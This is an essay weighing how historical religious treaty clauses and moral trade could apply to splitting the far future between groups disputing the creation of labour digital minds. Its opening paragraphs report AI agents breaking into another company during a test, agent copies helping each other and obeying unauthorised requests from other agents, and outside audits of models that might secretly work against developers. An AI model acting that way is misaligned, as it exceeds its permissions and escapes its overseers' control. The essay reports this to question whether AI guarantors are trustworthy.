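Recent incidents also cast doubt on the idea that many copies make a system safe. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. Error correction works when copies fail independently. Copies with the same flaw from training may all fail together or help each other, and then comparing them won't expose the problem. OpenAI now tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

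Outsiders are beginning to check such systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These agreements are an early, limited form of the inspection a treaty would require. OpenAI chose the inspectors and agreed what they could see, but a rival power would want its own inspectors, with access that nobody could withdraw. The announcement describes planned work, so it does not yet show what inspectors can find.

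AI has had more success at helping people reach agreement than at enforcing one. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* in which a language model took the opinions of small British groups on divisive questions of public policy and drafted statements the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants had no armies and nothing to lose if someone broke the agreement, so we can infer little from the experiment about parties who think each other's practices are abominable. Forethought's idea of superintelligent delegates searching for deals on everyone's behalf is still a proposal.

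These results concern today's models, while the claim about iron-clad contracts concerns much better ones. Developers may well solve the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that in September OpenAI thought the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI could cancel a release because it still controlled the model. Parties who had already given a guarantor control of their armies might be unable to take it back.

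## How would the old treaty clauses apply to a division of the future?

Anyone enforcing a division of the future will need a written agreement. The negotiators of 1555 and 1648 wrote clauses for most of the problems it would have to cover, and a hypothetical settlement shows which clauses could be reused.

Suppose two groups, A and B, sign a treaty that splits the galaxies within reach into equal halves. A's members believe that making digital minds for labour is slavery, so they leave their work to machines that nobody thinks can feel. B's members build billions of conscious digital minds, design them to enjoy working, and think they are content. Some decades later a third group, C, appears in both halves. Its members think separate minds are a mistake and want everyone to merge into one, which horrifies both A and B. Assume that a guarantor trusted by A and B will enforce whatever they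 agree, so the only question is what the terms should be.

### Authority and the baseline date

Under the Peace of Augsburg each prince set the religion of his own territory, and the others promised not to attack him for it. The same clause would let A ban labour minds in its half and let B build them in the other. A could still condemn B for building them, but could not attack B over it.

The parallel weakens because a prince ruled people who already existed. The duke of Bavaria could expel his Lutherans, but he could not create a million Catholics to replace them. B would decide who exists in its half and what they want, and this power causes most of the trouble with the later clauses.

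A border would also keep out less than it did in 1555. B's minds could design A's machines or run A's accounts from across the border, so A would have to decide whether to buy their work. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, suggests that labour clauses in modern trade agreements are a kind of moral bargain, in which a rich country opens its market and a poorer one moves its labour standards closer to the rich country's values. A could offer B access to its half on similar terms.

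The Peace of Westphalia protected churches and worship as they stood on 1 January 1624. A could ask for a similar baseline date for labour minds. B could then keep them wherever it had them on that date but could not introduce them elsewhere. People in B's half who share A's view could use the same date to keep their own towns free of labour minds.

Germany was full of churches in 1624, so using that year as the baseline settled thousands of disputes. When A and B sign, nearly every galaxy will be empty. If the baseline covered empty galaxies, B would have to give up labour minds almost everywhere and would refuse to sign, but a baseline limited to inhabited places would settle very little.

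The date would also have to be in the past. If the parties chose one five years ahead and B could double its minds every year, B would have 32 times as many by then. A judge can find out whether a village had a pastor, but may struggle to decide whether a backup or a paused program counts as a mind. Star systems or computing power would be easier to measure.

### When a share's holder changes its values

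In the Empire, a prince-bishop who converted lost his lands because they belonged to the church, while a duke who converted kept his because they belonged to his family. After 1648, the duke's subjects also kept their own worship. A and B would have to decide whether a share of the future belongs to a view, as a bishopric belonged to the church, or to the people who hold that view, as a duchy belonged to a family.

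Suppose that after a century most of B's members come to agree with A. Under the bishops' rule, they would forfeit their half to the minority who still wanted labour minds. The settlement would punish people for changing their minds and give the territory to those whom A most objected to. It would also give everyone a good reason to avoid questioning their own views.

Under the dukes' rule, B's members would keep their half and could stop making labour minds. But A and B would each gain a great deal by converting the other's leaders.

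Gebhard Truchsess announced his conversion at Cologne, so people knew when the reservation applied. A slow change of values would give no such signal. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People may also alter themselves into very different kinds of being. After ten thousand years, perhaps nobody in B's half would still hold the view that B signed for, and a forfeiture rule would have no heir to give the share to.

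In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith worries that some groups may not care much whether their successors share their values, and so keep the resources that others use to prevent change. If groups lost their shares when their values changed, all of them would have to devote resources to preventing change. The dukes' rule looks better, provided that communities already living in a share keep the protections they had.

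### Minds that never want to leave

In 1555 a dissenter could sell his property, pay his dues and leave. Under the 1648 terms, an emigrant could also keep his property and return to manage it as often as he needed, without a passport, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images.

If the right to leave applied here, any mind in B's half could ask to leave, B would have to transfer it, and A would have to give it a computer to run on. German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg* shows that lords could charge for release from servile obligations. B might likewise claim the cost of building a mind as a reasonable fee, which a mind made to work without pay could never afford. The settlement should rule out any charge for leaving.

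Even a free exit could be useless, because B can design minds that never want to leave. If the Lutherans of Salzburg had stayed despite an open road and land waiting for them, an observer could have taken that as a sign that they were fairly content. But if B opens the border and nobody crosses it in a hundred years, that may show only that B succeeded in designing minds that want to stay.

German rulers also shaped their subjects' wishes, through schools, sermons and catechisms. But this took generations and often failed. Salzburg's Protestants, for example, kept their faith in secret under successive Catholic archbishops. A designer could put the same wish into every copy of a mind before any copy begins to think.

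Exit also put pressure on rulers, because a prince who drove out his weavers lost their taxes and skills. B would lose nothing if one of its minds left, because it could quickly start a backup to continue the work.

A might propose that B build some workers without the built-in love of work, let them try several kinds of life, and ask which they preferred. B could fairly answer that these would be different minds. A violinist who had never cared for music would probably have chosen another career, and that doesn't make the actual violinist a slave. A might reply that nobody gave the violinist her love of music in order to profit from her playing. This is probably A's real objection, and B could not answer it by measuring how content the workers are.

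Another remedy would be to appoint guardians who could claim, on a mind's behalf, the right to leave. But a guardian who took a happy worker from B and altered it until it wanted freedom would be acting rather like the papal police who took Edgardo Mortara from his parents, and both B and the worker would consider it kidnapping.

Regulating how B makes minds seems more promising. The settlement could require B to make every new mind able to imagine other lives and change what it wants, and to tell it that it may leave. Inspectors could check much of this without deciding whether the minds were happy. Because the rule applies before a mind exists, nobody would have to remove it from a life it enjoys. But a builder could obey the rule and still make the wish to leave extremely rare, and A would still object to the minds that stayed.

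### Recruiting across the border

Augsburg barred a ruler from winning over another ruler's subjects or protecting them against their lord. Here the clause would stop A from sending B's minds arguments against their work and B from advertising labour minds to A's members. Each side might want this protection, since Carlsmith notes that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.

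If A and B copied the whole clause, it would defeat the right to leave, because a mind can hardly ask to move to A's half if nobody may tell it about that half. The guarantor should at least be free to tell every mind its rights. The negotiators of 1648 had already loosened the old rule by letting dissenters worship and send their children to school across the border.

The line between persuading and forcing is also harder to draw with digital minds. A sermon works through the listener's own judgement, but a message to a digital mind could contain code that changes what it wants. A sensible clause would permit arguments and forbid unauthorised alterations. C would still be a difficult case, because even if its missionaries persuade people honestly, someone who has merged with a billion others can't easily change his mind and return.

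Pressure can change beliefs without any preaching. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, after the church's president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Similarly, if A refused to trade with B until B gave up labour minds, B's grandchildren might sincerely come to agree with A. The parties would therefore have to say whether such an embargo counts as recruiting.

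A ban on recruiting would also favour B, because A gains supporters mainly by persuading people, whereas B could build a trillion minds that already agreed with it.

### Votes and minimum rules

For this reason A could never accept a common assembly that decided by majority vote. The Westphalian rule of separate deliberation fits well here because the two groups would have to agree, whatever their numbers, so B could not win by copying voters.

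Such a rule would also stop a majority from banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a present-day comparison. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could say are the best things money can buy.

The weakness appears when the two groups cannot agree. German Catholics and Protestants could tolerate a deadlock over a church, but here a deadlock would let B keep its minds at work, so B would have no reason to negotiate over them. A could ask for the opposite default on new technology, so that nobody could introduce a new kind of labour mind until both groups had approved it.

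Some rules should not depend on agreement in each new case. The 1648 treaty gave even dissenters whose worship was not recognised a place in the guild, the hospital and the churchyard. The minimum rule could forbid anyone in either half to make a mind suffer, to punish or rewrite it for refusing work, or to send it back if it escaped. By analogy with the hospital, B might also have to keep a mind running after its job ended.

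B could sign all this and expect to give up little, because it believes its minds are content and never refuse. A will also want the rule to ban slavery, and B will readily agree, while denying that it has any slaves.

### Latecomers and revision

The estates admitted the Reformed in 1648 but not the Anabaptists. Reformed princes had territories and armies by then, while the Anabaptists had neither, so power probably influenced the choice more than doctrine did.

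C would be in the Anabaptists' position, because A and B would have divided everything before it existed. A and B could prepare for this by leaving some galaxies unassigned. If they held back a tenth, each would start with 45 percent, and later groups could apply for that tenth.

The German estates dealt with one new confession in a century. A future in which thinking takes few resources and minds can alter themselves could produce thousands, and some would be fake. B could design a million minds with a slightly different creed and have them claim the reserve. The guarantor would need to check that a new group had formed independently, which is hard when one of the parties can create believers.

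A smaller clause from 1648 might serve C better. A community that took up its ruler's religion could ask him for public worship at its own expense, if nobody else lost anything by it. His successors could not take that worship away. C's members might likewise build their merged mind in a corner of B's half, using their own resources and only volunteers. B would have to tolerate something it found horrifying, but it would keep all its own settlements.

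Some groups could not join a settlement on any terms. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals would agree to stop a wasteful race for territory, but these groups enjoy the waste, so nobody has anything to offer them.

As for revision, the 1648 negotiators wrote their treaty into the promises that each new emperor made at his election, and declared it binding on people who had not been present. As in the peace of 1555, they meant the settlement to last until Christians reunited.

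A and B could use the same device by agreeing to terms that last until people know what digital minds are owed. They would have more reason for hope than the German estates did, because better science might show whether B's minds suffer, whereas no experiment could have settled what happens in the Mass. B could promise to stop making any kind of mind that an agreed panel found to be suffering, and it would have little to fear from signing if it sincerely expected to be cleared. The danger is that both sides would try to control the panel. Science would also not settle whether contented servitude is slavery, so that part of the settlement would need regular reviews. The Germans had to renegotiate when their settlement collapsed, but a trusted guarantor would prevent such a collapse, so A and B would not be forced to revisit their terms.

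### Trading restraint

If A still can't bear what B does under these clauses, A can try moral trade, offering B something B values in return for a change. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian, who starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. In return, her friend Paul, who cares about the poor but not about animals, gives up meat.

Suppose B also condemns one of A's practices. A keeps many of its planets wild, and B thinks the starvation and predation there are as bad as A thinks labour minds are. Each side values its own territory at 1 per unit, so each half is worth 0.5 to its owner. Each also loses 0.6 for every unit on which the other continues its practice, or 0.3 in total. Without a deal, each side ends up with 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

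Now suppose each side could give up its practice at the cost of a fifth of its share's value. Its half would then be worth 0.4 and it would have nothing left to condemn, so restraint on both sides doubles the result from 0.2 to 0.4. The four possible outcomes are:

| | B shows restraint | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A 0.4, B 0.4 | A 0.1, B 0.5 |
| **A carries on** | A 0.5, B 0.1 | A 0.2, B 0.2 |

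Each side does best if it keeps its own practice while the other gives its practice up, so the deal needs enforcement. The deal also fails if each side loses more by giving up its practice than it gains when the other gives up the practice it condemns. If giving up the practice removed 70 percent of a share's value, each side would end up with 0.15, which is worse than no deal.

How much B would lose by restraining itself depends on why it makes minds. If B only wants the work done, machines that feel nothing could do it almost as well. If B thinks that happy minds make a galaxy valuable, it would lose nearly everything by giving them up. Even then a trade might be possible, because A objects to making minds for labour, and B could keep its happy minds at leisure and give the work to machines.

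If B has no complaint about A, A must offer something else. Ord suggests a side payment when a simple exchange would leave one party worse off. With the same figures, A could give B territory. B would need at least an eighth of the whole to make up for its restraint, and A would gain by giving up any share below three-tenths. At exactly an eighth, A rises from 0.2 to 0.375.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side has to believe that the other is keeping its promise, and inspections and deposits can help with that. Each also has to believe that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal. For example, B might already have planned to replace its minds with cheaper machines. Ord thinks that contract law can't solve this second problem and that it gets worse the longer a deal runs, which is discouraging for a settlement meant to last millions of years.

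Ord is less worried about people who take up a practice to be paid to stop, because others would stop offering to pay if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That seems too relaxed for this case, because even if A stopped paying, B would already have built the minds and A would still have to live with them.

C could object to the whole bargain. Ord admits that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it, but he expects most trades to please more outsiders than they upset.

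### Would opponents agree to trade?

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments, with a total of 4,383 people, to test whether Americans were willing to make such deals. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and had met Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both give their money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. Half the respondents considered a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, and half considered one between supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

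Eighty-six percent agreed to the party deal and 73 percent to the abortion deal. People with stronger opinions on the issue were less willing. Pelc had expected that reading about vote trading in Congress would make such deals seem normal, but people who read about it became less willing.

When Pelc asked people for their main reservation, distrust of Taylor was the most common in both groups. But 29 percent of those asked about abortion chose a moral objection, compared with 18 percent of those asked about parties. The moral objections were that the deal would betray their beliefs or that nobody should make deals over such beliefs. These objections seem to matter more when the issue is closer to the kind of condemnation that divides A and B.

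Pelc made the second experiment harder by surveying 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the presidential election and offering public parks as the only alternative cause. About 83 percent still agreed, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones. In Pelc's model, a strongly committed opponent is a better partner because stopping his donation is worth more. But describing the opponent as strongly committed made almost no difference. Atheists were more willing than believers, and believers were less willing the more their religion mattered to them.

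He also tested whether a deal makes people think better of the other side. Half the sample answered questions about tolerance before the trade, and the other half after hearing that their opponent had accepted. The second half was slightly more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, nevertheless says that trading may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance, which is more than the draft's results support.

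The money in these experiments was imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by saying yes. In 2012 a website called RePledge planned to cancel out real donations to opposing campaigns and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether it was legal, while Pelc says the commission approved it and the founder ran out of money.

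Pelc's respondents were also giving up only a donation to a political fight, not the practice they were fighting over. The closest equivalent in the settlement would be for A and B to stop paying missionaries and spend the money on something both value, and the surveys are encouraging about a deal like that. Asking B to stop making minds is more like asking a devout Catholic to give up the Mass in exchange for a concession from the Lutherans, and Pelc's experiments did not test anything so demanding.
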